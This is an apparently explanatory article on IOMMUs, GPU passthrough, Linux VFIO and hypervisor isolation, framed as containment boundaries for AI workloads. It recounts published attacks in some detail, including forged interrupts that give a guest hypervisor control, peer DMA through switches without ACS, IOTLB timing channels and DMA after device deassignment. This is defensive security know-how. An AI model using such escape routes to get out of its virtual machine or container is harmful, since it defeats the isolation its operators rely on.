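# IOMMUs, GPU Passthrough and Virtual Machines as Containment Boundaries for AI Workloads

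## How a GPU reaches memory, and what an IOMMU and a hypervisor check

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most large AI models train and run on GPUs, usually on cards inside a server that also has ordinary processors (CPUs) and main memory. The server's owner often has little reason to trust the code on it. A cloud company rents GPUs to customers it has never met, and an AI developer may want to run a model, or programs the model wrote, without giving either access to the whole machine. Owners therefore put boundaries around the code. One is the virtual machine, a computer defined in software, with its own operating system. Another is the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit), hardware that checks which memory a device may access. Owners use both in device passthrough, which gives one virtual machine direct use of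 a physical card.

A program that uses a GPU is harder to contain than one that runs only on the CPU. A program on the CPU reaches memory only through the CPU's memory-management hardware, which the operating system controls. A GPU has its own route to main memory, and it runs code supplied by its user. In *Protection Strategies for Direct Access to Virtualized I/O Devices* (2008), Willmann, Rixner and Cox expected devices to make unrequested memory accesses mainly because of hardware failure, since devices are "typically not user-programmable". That was a fair assumption for the network cards and disk controllers of the time, but it does not hold for GPUs.

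### DMA and PCI Express

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write main memory without the CPU copying the data. The driver, the part of the operating system that runs the device, starts a transfer by writing a descriptor, which contains an address, a length and a few flags. It then notifies the device, which fetches the descriptor and moves the data. When the device has finished, it raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the CPU pause its current work and run the driver's code. In an example from Willmann and colleagues, a driver sending one network packet might write two descriptors, one for the packet's headers and one for its contents. A GPU driver does much the same with buffers of commands and model weights.

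On a machine without an IOMMU, the descriptor holds a physical address, and no hardware between the card and the memory checks it. If the driver gets the address wrong, the device overwrites whatever is there. A hostile driver can choose the address deliberately. GPUs have their own page tables, which the driver fills in, so an ordinary GPU program can reach only the memory that the driver has mapped for it. But in a rented virtual machine, the customer controls the driver and therefore those tables.

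The requests travel over PCI Express (PCIe), the packet-based links that connect GPUs, network cards and drives to the processor. Each device connects to a root port, directly or through a switch, and a block of hardware called the root complex joins the ports to the CPU and main memory. A write request carries an address and the data, and the sender gets no reply. A read request carries an address but no data, and the reply comes back in a separate packet, called a completion, with either the data or an error status. Every request also carries a 16-bit requester ID, made up of an 8-bit bus number, a 5-bit device number and a 3-bit function number. Linux writes the ID for bus 0, device 2, function 0 as 00:02.0.

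Software on the CPU controls the card through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO) and configuration space. In MMIO, the CPU reads and writes addresses that lead to the device's registers instead of to memory; a driver typically uses such a write to notify the GPU of new work. Configuration space is a smaller block of registers, present on every PCIe device, that system software uses to identify the device and set it up. In passthrough, a hypervisor can let a guest use the card's MMIO registers freely while keeping control of configuration space.

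### How an IOMMU looks up an address

The IOMMU sits between the PCIe devices and main memory, usually inside the root complex. Intel calls its version VT-d, and AMD calls its version AMD-Vi. The current VT-d specification (Intel, 2026) describes the lookup almost bit by bit.

The IOMMU uses the requester ID to find the device's page tables. System software keeps a root table in memory with 256 entries, one for each possible bus number. The entry for the request's bus points to a context table, which also has 256 entries, one for each device and function on that bus. The context entry assigns the device to a domain, an isolated environment with its own share of physical memory, and holds the address of that domain's page tables. Software often treats each virtual machine as one domain. If the context entry is missing, the IOMMU blocks the request, so a device that software hasn't set up cannot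 access memory.

The page tables turn the address in the request into a physical one. In the common layout the device uses 48-bit addresses and memory comes in pages of 4 KB. A page has 2¹² bytes, so the lowest 12 bits of the address give the position within the page and pass through unchanged. The other 36 bits select the page, nine at a time, through four levels of tables with 2⁹ = 512 entries each:

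48 = 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 12

Each entry in the first three levels points to a table at the next level, and each entry at the last level holds the address of a physical page. Entries also have permission bits for reading and writing. The IOMMU allows a read or write only if every entry on the path permits it. Software can therefore make a 2 MB region read-only by clearing one write bit at the third level.

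*x86 IOMMU Support*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, gives an example of the message that Linux logs when the IOMMU blocks a write. In the example, device 00:02.0 tries to write to address 0x6df084000, which splits up as follows.

| Level | Address bits | Memory covered by one entry | Entry used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47–39 | 512 GB | 0 |
| 2 | 38–30 | 1 GB | 27 |
| 3 | 29–21 | 2 MB | 248 |
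| 4 | 20–12 | 4 KB | 132 |
| Position in page | 11–0 | | 0 |

The IOMMU uses the requester ID to look up entry 0 of the root table (bus 0) and then entry 16 of the context table (device 2, function 0, at eight functions per device). Suppose the first three levels of page tables allow reads and writes, and entry 132 at the last level points to the physical page at 0x1a2b3c000 with read-only permission.

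The device first reads from 0x6df084010, sixteen bytes into the page. All four entries allow reads, so the IOMMU combines the physical page address with the offset to get 0x1a2b3c010 and forwards the request, and the completion returns the data. The device then writes to 0x6df084000. This uses the same four entries, but the last one lacks write permission, so the IOMMU blocks the request and Linux logs "PTE Write access is not set" with reason code 5, Intel's code for a write without write permission. A request to the next page, at 0x6df085000, would use entry 133 as its last entry, and even a read would fail if software had never filled that entry in.

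A blocked write is discarded, and the device may never detect this because writes get no reply even when they succeed. For a blocked read, Intel recommends returning a completion with an explicit error.

The device never handles the number 0x1a2b3c000. If a hostile GPU program guessed it and issued it as an address, the IOMMU would translate it like any other input address, starting a new walk that would probably end at an empty entry. In Intel's illustration, two devices in different domains both use address 4000h, and the hardware sends one to physical address 3000h and the other to 6000h. This is stronger protection than a list of forbidden regions, because a device has no address it can use to request someone else's memory, as long as every request goes through the tables and the tables are correct.

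Several kinds of traffic fall outside that condition. On Intel platforms, a four-byte write to an address between 0xFEE00000 and 0xFEEFFFFF is an interrupt and skips the page tables. The IOMMU checks and routes these writes using a separate table, because a device could otherwise use them to send the CPU arbitrary interrupts. Two devices below the same switch may exchange data without passing through the IOMMU, unless software turns on Access Control Services (ACS), PCIe features that force such traffic upward. Intel also recommends ACS on the root ports, to stop a device from forging another's requester ID. Address Translation Services (ATS), another PCIe feature, lets a device mark a request as already translated.

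An IOMMU also enforces nothing at start-up until software has built its tables and switched it on. A malicious device that is active before then can insert entries in those tables. In 2021 Intel added a mode in which the hardware blocks all DMA during this setup.

Four table reads for each access would be slow, so the IOMMU caches recent translations. Software that takes a page away from a device must also clear the cached translation, or the IOMMU may keep applying the old permission. The cache also leaks information, because all devices behind one IOMMU share it. In *IOTLB-SC*, Tiemann, Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2023) put a card with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, behind the same IOMMU as an Nvidia T4 GPU that was running a database. The FPGA filled part of the cache with its own translations and timed its later memory accesses. A slow access meant that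 the GPU had pushed an entry out. The researchers used these timings to record traces of the database's activity. They also built two covert channels, one of them between two devices with no CPU involved. The attacker needs a programmable device behind the victim's IOMMU, which limits who can do this. But the IOMMU's permission checks don't stop the attack, because the FPGA accesses only pages it is entitled to use.

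### The hypervisor's second layer of page tables

A hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. The physical machine and its system software are called the host, and each virtual machine is called a guest. The hypervisor limits which memory a guest's CPU code can reach, roughly as the IOMMU does for devices.

Any modern operating system keeps page tables that map a program's virtual addresses to physical ones. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor keeps a second set, the second-stage tables, that map the guest's "physical" addresses to host-physical ones. The CPU applies both sets to every access by the guest. The guest's operating system can rewrite its own tables freely, but it has no access to the hypervisor's tables, which determine which real memory, if any, each guest-physical address maps to.

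When the hypervisor assigns a GPU to a guest, the GPU's driver runs inside that guest and has only guest-physical addresses to put into descriptors. If the GPU used those addresses without translation, it would access the wrong pages, quite possibly another guest's. The hypervisor therefore gives the IOMMU the same guest-to-host mapping that it gives the CPU, and points the GPU's context entry at it. A guest-physical address then refers to the same memory whether the guest's CPU or its GPU uses it, and neither can reach memory outside the guest. Passthrough is fast because the hypervisor is not involved in the GPU's work most of the time. Intel expects the hypervisor to intervene when the guest accesses protected resources such as configuration space or interrupt settings.

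Newer IOMMUs can apply two layers of address translation themselves, so the guest can run its own DMA page tables on top of the hypervisor's. This is slow when nothing is cached, because a single access then requires reading 24 table entries. The guest's four tables and the final page each have a guest-physical address that takes four reads to translate, and the IOMMU also reads one entry from each guest table (5 × 4 + 4 = 24).

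Willmann and colleagues compared five ways to control how much of a guest's memory its device can reach. At one extreme, the guest asks the hypervisor for a mapping before each transfer; the hypervisor checks that the guest owns the pages, creates the mapping, and removes it when the transfer ends. At the other extreme, the hypervisor maps all of the guest's memory once and leaves it mapped. All five approaches protected guests from one another equally well, but they differed in how well they protected memory within a guest. The permanent mapping had almost no effect on speed, but it let a faulty driver direct the device to any page the guest owned. This matters little if a hostile workload is alone in its virtual machine, but it matters a good deal if the operator has put monitoring software or passwords in the same guest, because the GPU can then read and overwrite them without being blocked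 by the IOMMU.

One of the five approaches used no IOMMU. Instead, the hypervisor checked the descriptors and wrote them itself. The paper reports the surprising result that this was sometimes faster than the hardware methods. But this approach works only if the device follows its descriptors, which is a lot to assume of a GPU that users program. An IOMMU doesn't depend on that assumption because it checks the requests the device sends.

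Many AI workloads run in containers instead of virtual machines. A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the operating system shows a restricted set of files, network connections and other processes. It has no second-stage page tables and no kernel (the privileged core of an operating system) of its own, so its system calls go to the host's kernel and its GPU commands go to a driver in that kernel. If an attacker in a container exploits a bug in the driver to run code with the driver's privileges, they gain control of the host's kernel, including the part that writes the IOMMU's tables. In a virtual machine with its own GPU, the same bug would give them control of the guest's kernel, which a paying customer has anyway.

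### IOMMU passthrough mode is not device passthrough

Linux's IOMMU passthrough mode is easy to confuse with device passthrough, which gives a guest direct use of a card and relies on the IOMMU to confine the card. An administrator selects IOMMU passthrough mode for the host's own devices with the boot option `iommu=pt`. According to the help text of the kernel option *CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_PASSTHROUGH*, the mode gives trusted devices unrestricted access to memory. The address a device issues is used as the physical address. When VT-d hardware works this way, it checks that the address is not too large for the platform but does not check access rights.

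Deacon, who wrote a patch adding a general Linux option for this mode, wanted to speed up host devices by avoiding the overhead of translation, while VFIO, the Linux framework that hands devices to guests, kept translation for isolation. The two kinds of passthrough can therefore coexist on one server, with translation bypassed for the host's network card but applied to all of a guest GPU's memory accesses. Intel (2024) recommends this arrangement in a tuning guide for its network cards, noting that virtual machines keep the benefits of VT-d.

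The setting is a bigger concern with containers. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*, a page in the documentation for its GPU software, recommends passthrough mode for its Instinct data-centre accelerators and explains that the whole platform then shares one address space. If an operator follows that advice on a host and separates customers with containers, the IOMMU works but does not restrict the GPU's access to memory. Only the driver and the GPU's own page tables restrict it. The operator could instead leave translation on, which would require the driver to map each buffer before the GPU could use it.

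Windows can confine a host's GPU in that way. Microsoft introduced the feature in version 1803 of Windows 10, but enables it by default only on PCs that use Application Guard, a virtualised mode of the Edge browser. The hardware still depends on careful software, because a request that arrives while Windows is switching the GPU from one set of IOMMU mappings to another may go to the wrong place. Windows therefore stops sending work to the GPU, waits for existing work to finish, and requires the driver to keep the card off the bus until the switch is over.

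### Four sources of harm

Whether these checks are enough depends on who or what causes the trouble and whether it threatens the secrecy of data, its integrity (nobody has altered it), or the availability of the machine.

Hostile code in a guest is the case that IOMMUs and hypervisors handle best. The attacker may control everything in the virtual machine, including its kernel and GPU driver, and can tell the GPU to access any address. Willmann and colleagues call this a "bad-address" fault and distinguish it from "invalid use", where a descriptor still points at memory that now has another purpose. Correct page tables prevent both faults from reaching memory outside the guest. They don't prevent timing leaks, or attacks in which the guest sends a malformed message through a channel that the host opened on purpose, such as a virtual network card, and exploits a bug in the host's code.

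An attacker who compromises a device controls the card itself, perhaps through its firmware. If the card ignores its descriptors, the IOMMU catches that. If it forges its requester ID or marks requests as already translated, the outcome depends on how the host has configured PCIe. The card can also stay within its permissions and write misleading data into a buffer that the host's driver will read and trust. The IOMMU doesn't catch this because it checks addresses and permissions, not the contents of the data.

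Neither mechanism protects a customer from a hostile host. The host's software writes both the second-stage tables and the IOMMU's tables, so an operator, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, can map a customer's memory anywhere. Customers worried about this need protection that the host does not control, such as encrypted memory.

The remaining source is a failing device, which involves no attacker. An IOMMU blocks stray writes from a broken GPU just as it blocks malicious ones, so secrecy and integrity between guests may survive the failure. However, it does not keep the GPU available. A GPU that stops answering or floods its link with errors breaks no page-table rule, and the IOMMU does not monitor device health; PCIe has separate mechanisms for reporting such errors. Even a successful block can take the card out of service, and Intel notes that the device then typically needs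 a reset before it can work again.

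## Linux VFIO: assigning one GPU to one virtual machine

Linux hosts usually run virtual machines with KVM and QEMU. KVM, part of the kernel, runs the guest's code on the CPU and maintains its second-stage page tables. QEMU, an ordinary process, supplies the rest of the virtual computer. Because an ordinary process isn't allowed to operate hardware itself, QEMU relies on the kernel's VFIO to give its guest a GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*, a virtual machine with its own device is, from the host's perspective, a driver running outside the kernel. The kernel controls which memory the GPU can reach, so it doesn't have to trust that driver or QEMU.

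### Taking the GPU from the host

Suppose a host driver is using a GPU at address 03:00.0. An administrator detaches the driver by writing the card's address to the driver's `unbind` file, then gives the card's vendor and device numbers to vfio-pci, VFIO's driver for PCI devices. vfio-pci keeps other host drivers from using the card and controls what QEMU may do with it, but it can't run computations on the GPU.

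VFIO has an older and a newer interface. In the older one, binding the card to vfio-pci creates a file such as `/dev/vfio/26`, where 26 is the number of the card's IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices that the platform can isolate from all others. The administrator makes QEMU's user account the owner of this file so that QEMU can use the card without root privileges. QEMU opens the group, adds it to a "container" that holds the DMA mappings, and requests access to the card. The kernel refuses if a host driver is still using any other device in the group, except a switch, bridge or root port. The administrator can bind any conflicting device to vfio-pci as well, or leave it without a driver.

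*IOMMUFD*, by Gunthorpe and Tian, describes the newer interface, through which programs manage IOMMU page tables. Each card has its own file, such as `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0`. After opening the file, QEMU can't use the card until it binds the card to a handle from `/dev/iommu`. Binding claims ownership of the card's DMA. A group can have only one DMA owner, so the kernel rejects the request if a host driver or another virtual machine already holds a device in the group. The kernel developers intend to retire the older interface eventually, but the rule about groups applies to both.

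VFIO can also work without an IOMMU if the `enable_unsafe_noiommu_mode` parameter is set. The card can then reach any physical memory, so this mode is unsuitable for a host with untrusted guests.

### Why the group is the unit of isolation

Linux assigns devices to virtual machines by group rather than individually, even though an IOMMU can keep separate page tables for every requester ID. VFIO's maintainer, Williamson (2014), gives two reasons in *iommu groups inside and out*. First, some devices share an ID. A bridge to the older PCI bus puts its own ID on requests from every device behind it, so the IOMMU can't tell them apart. Second, and more important for GPUs, devices can send traffic directly to each other unless ACS prevents it. Switches, root ports and cards with several functions can all allow this traffic.

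A switch routes requests by address. At start-up, system software gives each device a range of addresses for its registers, and each switch port records the ranges of the devices below it. If a device issues an address in its neighbour's range, the switch can send the request directly to that neighbour. This is useful when one owner controls both devices and they use physical addresses. But a GPU assigned to a guest issues guest-physical addresses, which the switch cannot translate.

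In this example, a server has GPU A (03:00.0) and GPU B (04:00.0) on two ports of the same switch, below a root port that supports ACS. GPU B's registers occupy host addresses 0x90000000 to 0x9FFFFFFF. The operator wants to give GPU A to customer A and GPU B to customer B. In customer A's virtual machine, guest-physical address 0x90001000 is ordinary memory, which the hypervisor has mapped to host-physical address 0x250001000. Customer A's driver tells GPU A to write a result to guest-physical address 0x90001000.

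If the switch lacks ACS, it may match 0x90001000 to GPU B's range and deliver the write to GPU B, 0x1000 bytes into its registers. The write bypasses the IOMMU. Customer A loses the result, and GPU B receives a write that customer B's driver never sent. A hostile customer could do this on purpose. On many data-centre GPUs the address range also covers the card's memory, so the attacker might be able to read or alter customer B's model weights.

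With ACS turned on, the port above GPU A sends the request upwards instead. The IOMMU receives it with requester ID 03:00.0, looks up 0x90001000 in customer A's page tables, and directs the write to 0x250001000. If customer A had no memory at 0x90001000, the IOMMU would block the write.

Linux can't detect whether a switch without ACS takes these shortcuts, so it assumes that it does. Under Williamson's rule, everything below the highest device that lacks ACS belongs in one group, and here that includes both GPUs. The operator can assign both GPUs to one virtual machine, or assign one and leave the other idle, but VFIO doesn't allow them to be split between two virtual machines.

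### What the ACS override changes

Many people with unsuitable hardware bypass this restriction with a kernel patch, which Williamson posted as *Enable overrides for missing ACS capabilities* (2013). It adds a boot option, `pcie_acs_override`, that applies to all downstream ports, all multifunction devices or one named model. When the kernel checks whether a selected device has ACS, the patch returns 1, meaning yes, without changing any setting in the switch.

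| | Switch without ACS | Switch with ACS on | Switch without ACS, override on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups Linux reports | Both GPUs in one | One for each GPU | One for each GPU |
| Can two customers have one GPU each? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where GPU A's write to 0x90001000 may go | GPU B | Customer A's memory | GPU B |

The override often appears to work. In normal use, a write is misdirected only if the address of a guest's DMA buffer also falls in a neighbour's range, and Williamson warns that this may be too rare for anyone to connect the resulting fault with the override. A hostile driver, however, can choose such an address deliberately. In a message quoted by Yaegashi (2016), in *fitlet I211 PCI passthrough*, Williamson explains that the patch is not in the official kernel because it is "potentially unsafe". Others have carried it anyway. Derumier (2014), in *add override_for_missing_acs_capabilities.patch*,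 submitted it to Proxmox, a virtualisation platform, because some Radeon graphics cards needed it for passthrough.

Some hardware isolates its devices without advertising ACS, and Linux can make exceptions for it. Another of Williamson's patches (2014) checks certain Intel root ports for an isolation feature and turns it on if the firmware hasn't. Unlike the override, this changes what the hardware does. For other devices, the kernel developers rely on the manufacturer to confirm that they are isolated. A reader of Williamson's blog had two similar Dell servers with Intel network cards. One server put its card's two ports in separate groups, and the other put them in a single group. The first ran Red Hat's version of Linux, and Red Hat had confirmed with Intel that the ports were isolated. Linux's groups therefore depend partly on what its developers know about the hardware, so a larger group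 doesn't necessarily mean a less secure card.

Xen is a hypervisor that runs beneath all the operating systems on a machine, including a privileged one, called dom0, that normally manages the hardware. In *Determining iommu groups in Xen?*, Kay (2014) observed that Xen, unlike VFIO, did not seem to stop users from splitting an IOMMU group.

### Mapping the guest's memory

Once QEMU owns the group, it has to make the guest's memory available to the GPU. For each block of memory, it tells the kernel the block's virtual address in QEMU's own process, its length, the address the GPU will use for it, and whether the GPU may read it, write to it or both. The kernel finds the physical pages and enters them in the IOMMU's tables.

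The kernel requires QEMU to specify memory by virtual address rather than physical page number, so that QEMU can map only memory it already has. A guest that exploits a bug to take over QEMU still can't use VFIO to give the GPU access to the kernel's memory or another customer's.

The kernel also pins the pages, keeping them in the same physical place until QEMU removes the mapping. Otherwise the kernel might move a page to disk and give the physical memory to another program while the IOMMU was still sending the GPU's writes there. Because the hypervisor usually doesn't know which pages the guest's driver will use, it normally maps and pins all of the guest's memory. For a guest with 64 GB, that is 2³⁶ / 2¹² = 2²⁴ pages of 4 KB, or about 16.8 million. Williamson's talk *VFIO PCI device assignment breaks free of KVM* lists the drawbacks: the host can't swap the guest's memory to disk or share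 identical pages between guests, and the guest depends on one physical device, which makes it harder to move to another machine.

IOMMUFD also supports the two-layer translation available in newer IOMMUs. The guest can further restrict what its GPU may access, for example to protect itself from a bug in its own driver, but it cannot expand that access because the host kernel controls the second layer.

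If the GPU attempts a forbidden access, the IOMMU on a PC server blocks the request. The hardware on IBM's POWER machines instead cuts off the device's whole "partitionable endpoint", a part of the PCIe tree that the system isolates and recovers as a unit.

### Registers the guest can reach

The guest's driver also needs to control the card. vfio-pci reports the card's MMIO regions to QEMU, QEMU maps them into its process, and KVM adds them to the guest's second-stage tables. The driver can then write to the GPU's registers at nearly full speed, without involving the host. The CPU limits the guest to the pages that contain this card's registers, but neither KVM nor VFIO examines what the guest writes there.

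Configuration space needs more supervision because it includes the base address registers, which set the addresses that the card responds to. If a guest could change these freely, it might move its card into another device's address range. Host software therefore intercepts accesses to configuration space and handles each one according to the register involved. Rajapaksha, Koteshwara and colleagues, in *VFIO: Very Frightening I/O?*, distinguish five classes.

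| Class of register | What happens when the guest uses it |
|---|---|
| Passed through | The access goes to the card |
| Hidden by vfio-pci | The guest can't find the register |
| Emulated by vfio-pci | The host kernel supplies a virtual version |
| Emulated by QEMU | QEMU supplies a virtual version |
| Unassigned | No standard feature claims the address, but the access can still reach the card |

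Any restriction that protects the host has to be in vfio-pci, which runs in the host's kernel, rather than in QEMU. QEMU's emulation can make a card look right to the guest's operating system, but a guest that has taken over QEMU can skip that emulation and send requests to vfio-pci directly. This is why vfio-pci emulates the base address registers.

The weak point is the unassigned registers in configuration space. PCIe extended this space from 256 bytes to 4,096, and much of the extension has no standard use. PCIe 2.0 introduced a standard way for manufacturers to label their own registers, but Rajapaksha and colleagues found that many manufacturers put them in unassigned areas instead, for internal features or particular customers. VFIO has no description of these registers, so it cannot check whether a write is safe, and guests' writes to them have crashed hosts.

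### How forged interrupts led to interrupt remapping

An assigned GPU needs to send interrupts to its guest. With VFIO, the host kernel sets up the card's interrupt messages, receives them, and signals QEMU or KVM, which raises a virtual interrupt in the guest. The guest has no direct control over the card's interrupt settings, which for some years seemed like enough protection.

In the original format, the four bytes that a device writes to the interrupt address range include a vector, a number that selects the CPU's handler, and a delivery mode, which determines how the CPU treats the message. In *Following the White Rabbit*, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska (2011) realised that a guest could produce the same write with ordinary DMA. They tested this on Xen 4.0.1 with an Intel network card assigned to a guest. The card could split incoming packets between two addresses, so they directed the first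 128 bytes to a harmless buffer and the rest to the interrupt range. They then sent a ping with 90 bytes of data. The reply was 132 bytes long, and its last four bytes, which the researchers had chosen, became an interrupt on the host. The attack used an unmodified card and needed only a hostile driver.

One of their forged messages used a reserved delivery mode to signal a processor to restart from an address the attacker partly controlled. Intel's processors delay such a restart while a hypervisor is running, which limited the attack's value. Their working exploit forged a hypercall, a guest's request to the hypervisor. Xen accepted hypercalls through interrupt vector 0x82, and its handler assumed that a guest had made the call.

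1. The guest makes a real hypercall and puts the data for it in the network card's MMIO region. Reading from there is slow, so Xen spends a long time copying the data.
2. During the copy, the card sends an interrupt with vector 0x82. Xen handles it as a second hypercall, which fails, and leaves the error code −38 in one of the CPU's registers.
3. Xen goes back to the interrupted copy, which was using the same register for the number of bytes left to copy. Read as an unsigned 64-bit number, −38 is almost 2⁶⁴, so Xen copies far past the end of its buffer.
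4. The guest's data overwrite the table that holds the addresses of the CPU's interrupt and exception handlers. The copy then reaches a page that isn't present. The CPU looks up the handler for that error and runs the attacker's code with the hypervisor's privileges.

The IOMMU's page tables were active throughout but didn't apply to the forged interrupts. Interrupt remapping closes this gap by using a separate IOMMU table for interrupts. In the newer format, an interrupt message contains only an index into that table. The host writes each table entry, which specifies the vector, delivery mode and destination CPU, and the IOMMU checks that the device is allowed to use that entry. A device can then raise only the interrupts that the host has set up for it. The hardware may still accept the old format for compatibility, unless the host disables that format or enables x2APIC, a newer mode of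 the CPU's interrupt controller that blocks it.

Xen's security advisory *VT-d (PCI passthrough) MSI trap injection* (2011) warned that a guest with an assigned device could take over any host that lacked interrupt remapping, whether it ran Xen, KVM or another hypervisor. Software could not fix the problem completely, but the patch Jackson (2011) sent with the advisory in *Xen security advisory CVE-2011-1898* denied the attacker control by making Xen crash when it detected a forged hypercall. Deegan (2011), a Xen developer, wrote that the only real fix was for the hardware to remap interrupts and the hypervisor to enforce it.

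On a newer machine that supported interrupt remapping, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska altered the firmware's description of the hardware before Xen started, so Xen ran without remapping even though its boot options required the IOMMU. One of the 2011 patches makes Xen stop instead. Linux's VFIO refuses by default to assign a device if the platform can't isolate interrupts, although an administrator can override this with `allow_unsafe_interrupts`. According to *Xen Security Advisory 36 (CVE-2013-0153)* (2013), Xen used one interrupt remapping table for the whole machine on AMD systems to avoid a bug in early hardware, so any guest with a suitable device could send interrupts to other guests and to dom0.

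### Which attacks still worked in 2014

By then, researchers had described many attacks through assigned devices but had tried few of them on systems of the time. In *On the Feasibility of Software Attacks on Commodity Virtual Machine Monitors* (2014), Pék, Lanzi and colleagues built and ran a range of these attacks on a machine with an Intel Core i5-2500 processor, a Q67 chipset and an assigned Intel network card. They used Xen 4.2 and KVM from Linux 3.5 in seven configurations, some with interrupt remapping and x2APIC turned off.

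Most of the attacks failed to get out of the virtual machine. The hypervisor's emulation kept a guest's configuration changes from reaching devices it didn't own. When a guest tried to move its network card's registers on top of another device's, the card stopped responding inside the guest, and in one KVM test the host detected the overlap and killed the guest. The IOMMU blocked DMA to other guests and to the host. DMA within the guest succeeded, and the researchers used it to read the guest kernel's code, as expected from Willmann and colleagues' analysis of permanent mappings.

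One attack worked in every guest configuration, including those with all protections on. The researchers wrote a program, PTFuzz, that made the card send interrupt messages with unusual contents. Some were invalid because they had a vector below 16 or the wrong length. The platform correctly blocked these messages but then recorded a system error, and on machines set up to report such errors, the chipset sent a non-maskable interrupt (NMI) to a host CPU. An NMI signals urgent problems such as hardware faults, and the CPU can't ignore it. Interrupt remapping doesn't apply to an NMI because the NMI doesn't identify the device that caused it.

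Depending on its settings, the host might respond to the blocked message by reporting a faulty chipset, which could lead the administrator to replace a good motherboard, or by halting, which would take down every other guest. The researchers reproduced the halt. They also considered whether an attacker could use the NMI to run code on the host, as Wojtczuk and Rutkowska had done with a forged hypercall, but judged this difficult because an NMI handler restores the registers it uses. The attack therefore threatened availability much more than secrecy.

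Xen's *Intel VT-d Interrupt Remapping engines can be evaded by native NMI interrupts* (2013) listed two possible workarounds for the flaw: turn off system-error reporting in the chipset, or hide only the kind of error that these messages cause. Both can also hide real faults, which server operators want to know about. The second depends on the chipset, and Pék and colleagues expected hypervisor developers to need a new patch for each new model. Matousek (2013), who recorded the flaw for Red Hat under the same title, called it a hardware issue affecting every hypervisor that uses VT-d for passthrough. Red Hat closed the entry without a fix.

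These tests used one network card and a desktop chipset, so they don't show how a current GPU server would behave. The method still applies to GPUs, because a guest's driver can also direct a GPU's DMA. An operator could run similar tests on a new server model before renting it out, and should watch the host's error logs as well as its memory.

### Resetting the card and taking it back

When the guest shuts down, QEMU closes the card, and the kernel removes the DMA mappings and unpins the memory. vfio-pci also withdraws the card's permission to start DMA and tries to reset it. The order of these steps matters because the guest may have left work running on the card.

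Pék and colleagues described the danger in 2014. A guest can program its card to write continuously to the host's addresses. The IOMMU blocks these writes while the guest has the card. When the hypervisor returns the card to the host, it changes the IOMMU's tables so that the host's driver can use the card. If the card wasn't reset first, it is still writing, and the new tables allow the writes. The researchers noticed this problem after a firmware update on another test machine, when KVM began to allow passthrough because the firmware reported an IOMMU that the chipset didn't support. They warned that a built-in device on such a machine might also lack a function-level reset, the PCIe command that resets one device without restarting the others.

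Five years later, Durrant, a developer at Citrix, found the same kind of flaw in Xen. Xen's *passed through PCI devices may corrupt host memory after deassignment* (XSA-302, 2019) explains that Xen returned a device to dom0 as soon as its guest was destroyed or gave it up. Any DMA still in progress could then reach critical host data. Because the guest could choose the DMA addresses, a customer could use the flaw to gain the host's privileges. The patches quarantine returned devices to keep them away from dom0's memory.

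That fix took effect only when an administrator had prepared the device with one particular Xen command, but many used Linux's own device files, boot options or libvirt, a common management tool. Xen's *Device quarantine for alternate pci assignment methods* (2019) followed less than four weeks later. Xen now quarantines a device by default when its guest is destroyed, and an administrator has to release the device before dom0 can use it again. In 2021, Xen's *PCI devices with RMRRs not deassigned correctly* reported another fault at guest shutdown, which affected devices for which the firmware reserves areas of memory.

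If a Linux host uses IOMMU passthrough mode and its own driver takes back the GPU, a leftover write to an address chosen by the previous customer would go, untranslated, to the same physical address in the host's memory. An operator can avoid this by leaving the GPU bound to vfio-pci between customers.

The next customer faces a similar risk, because QEMU will map that customer's memory at many of the same guest-physical addresses. The operator should therefore confirm that the reset worked before attaching the card to a new guest. If the GPU fails to reset, as some do, the safe course is to keep it out of use, even if recovering it means restarting the whole server.

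## Fly.io and Google Cloud: renting GPUs to untrusted customers

Fly.io, a small cloud company that owns its servers, opened a GPU rental service to all its customers in February 2024. Anyone with an account could run their own code on an NVIDIA A100, a large data-centre GPU, from $2.50 an hour, as Willison noted in *GPUs on Fly.io are available to everyone!* (2024). The company closed the service in the summer of 2026 because too few customers wanted it.

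Fly.io's ordinary product, the Fly Machine, runs a customer's container image (a program packaged with the files it needs) in a dedicated virtual machine. A GPU Machine was a Fly Machine with a physical NVIDIA GPU attached by passthrough. In *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (2025), Fly.io recalls that GPUs "terrified our security team", because a GPU moves data by DMA in several directions, sometimes directly to other GPUs, while running whatever computation the customer chooses.

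### Why GPU Machines used a different hypervisor

Fly.io runs its other machines on Firecracker, a very small hypervisor that can start a virtual machine in milliseconds. Firecracker doesn't support GPUs, according to Fly.io's guide *Getting Started with Fly GPUs*, so the company ran GPU Machines on Cloud Hypervisor, a project started by Intel. Cloud Hypervisor is also written in Rust and its code is similar to Firecracker's, but it can pass PCI devices through to a guest.

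QEMU would have been easier, because NVIDIA's software already worked with it. Fly.io's engineers thought they could have made a reasonable security case for QEMU too. They rejected it mainly because their customers expected machines to start almost instantly.

### Whole GPUs instead of slices

Many customers need much less than a whole A100, and Fly.io at first hoped to sell them slices. NVIDIA offers two ways to divide a card. With vGPU, NVIDIA's driver on the host presents several virtual GPUs to different guests. Each guest gets a fixed share of the card's memory, and the guests usually take turns using its processing units. MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) divides the hardware itself into instances, each with its own processing units, memory and share of the cache.

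| | Whole-GPU passthrough | vGPU | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | The physical card | A virtual GPU | A hardware partition |
| Who else uses the card at the same time | Nobody | Other guests | Customers with other partitions |
| Does the host need NVIDIA's driver? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result at Fly.io | In service from 2024 to 2026 | Never worked with Cloud Hypervisor | Never worked with Fly Machines |

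Fly.io spent three months trying to get MIG or vGPU working, according to *We're Cutting L40S Prices In Half* (2024). As far as its engineers could tell, MIG gave them only an identifier that a program could use to ask the host's driver for a slice of the GPU, but passthrough needs a PCI device with its own requester ID. With vGPU, the obstacle was NVIDIA's closed-source host driver, which didn't support Cloud Hypervisor. The engineers edited the driver's binary code to make it treat their hypervisor as QEMU, but eventually gave up.

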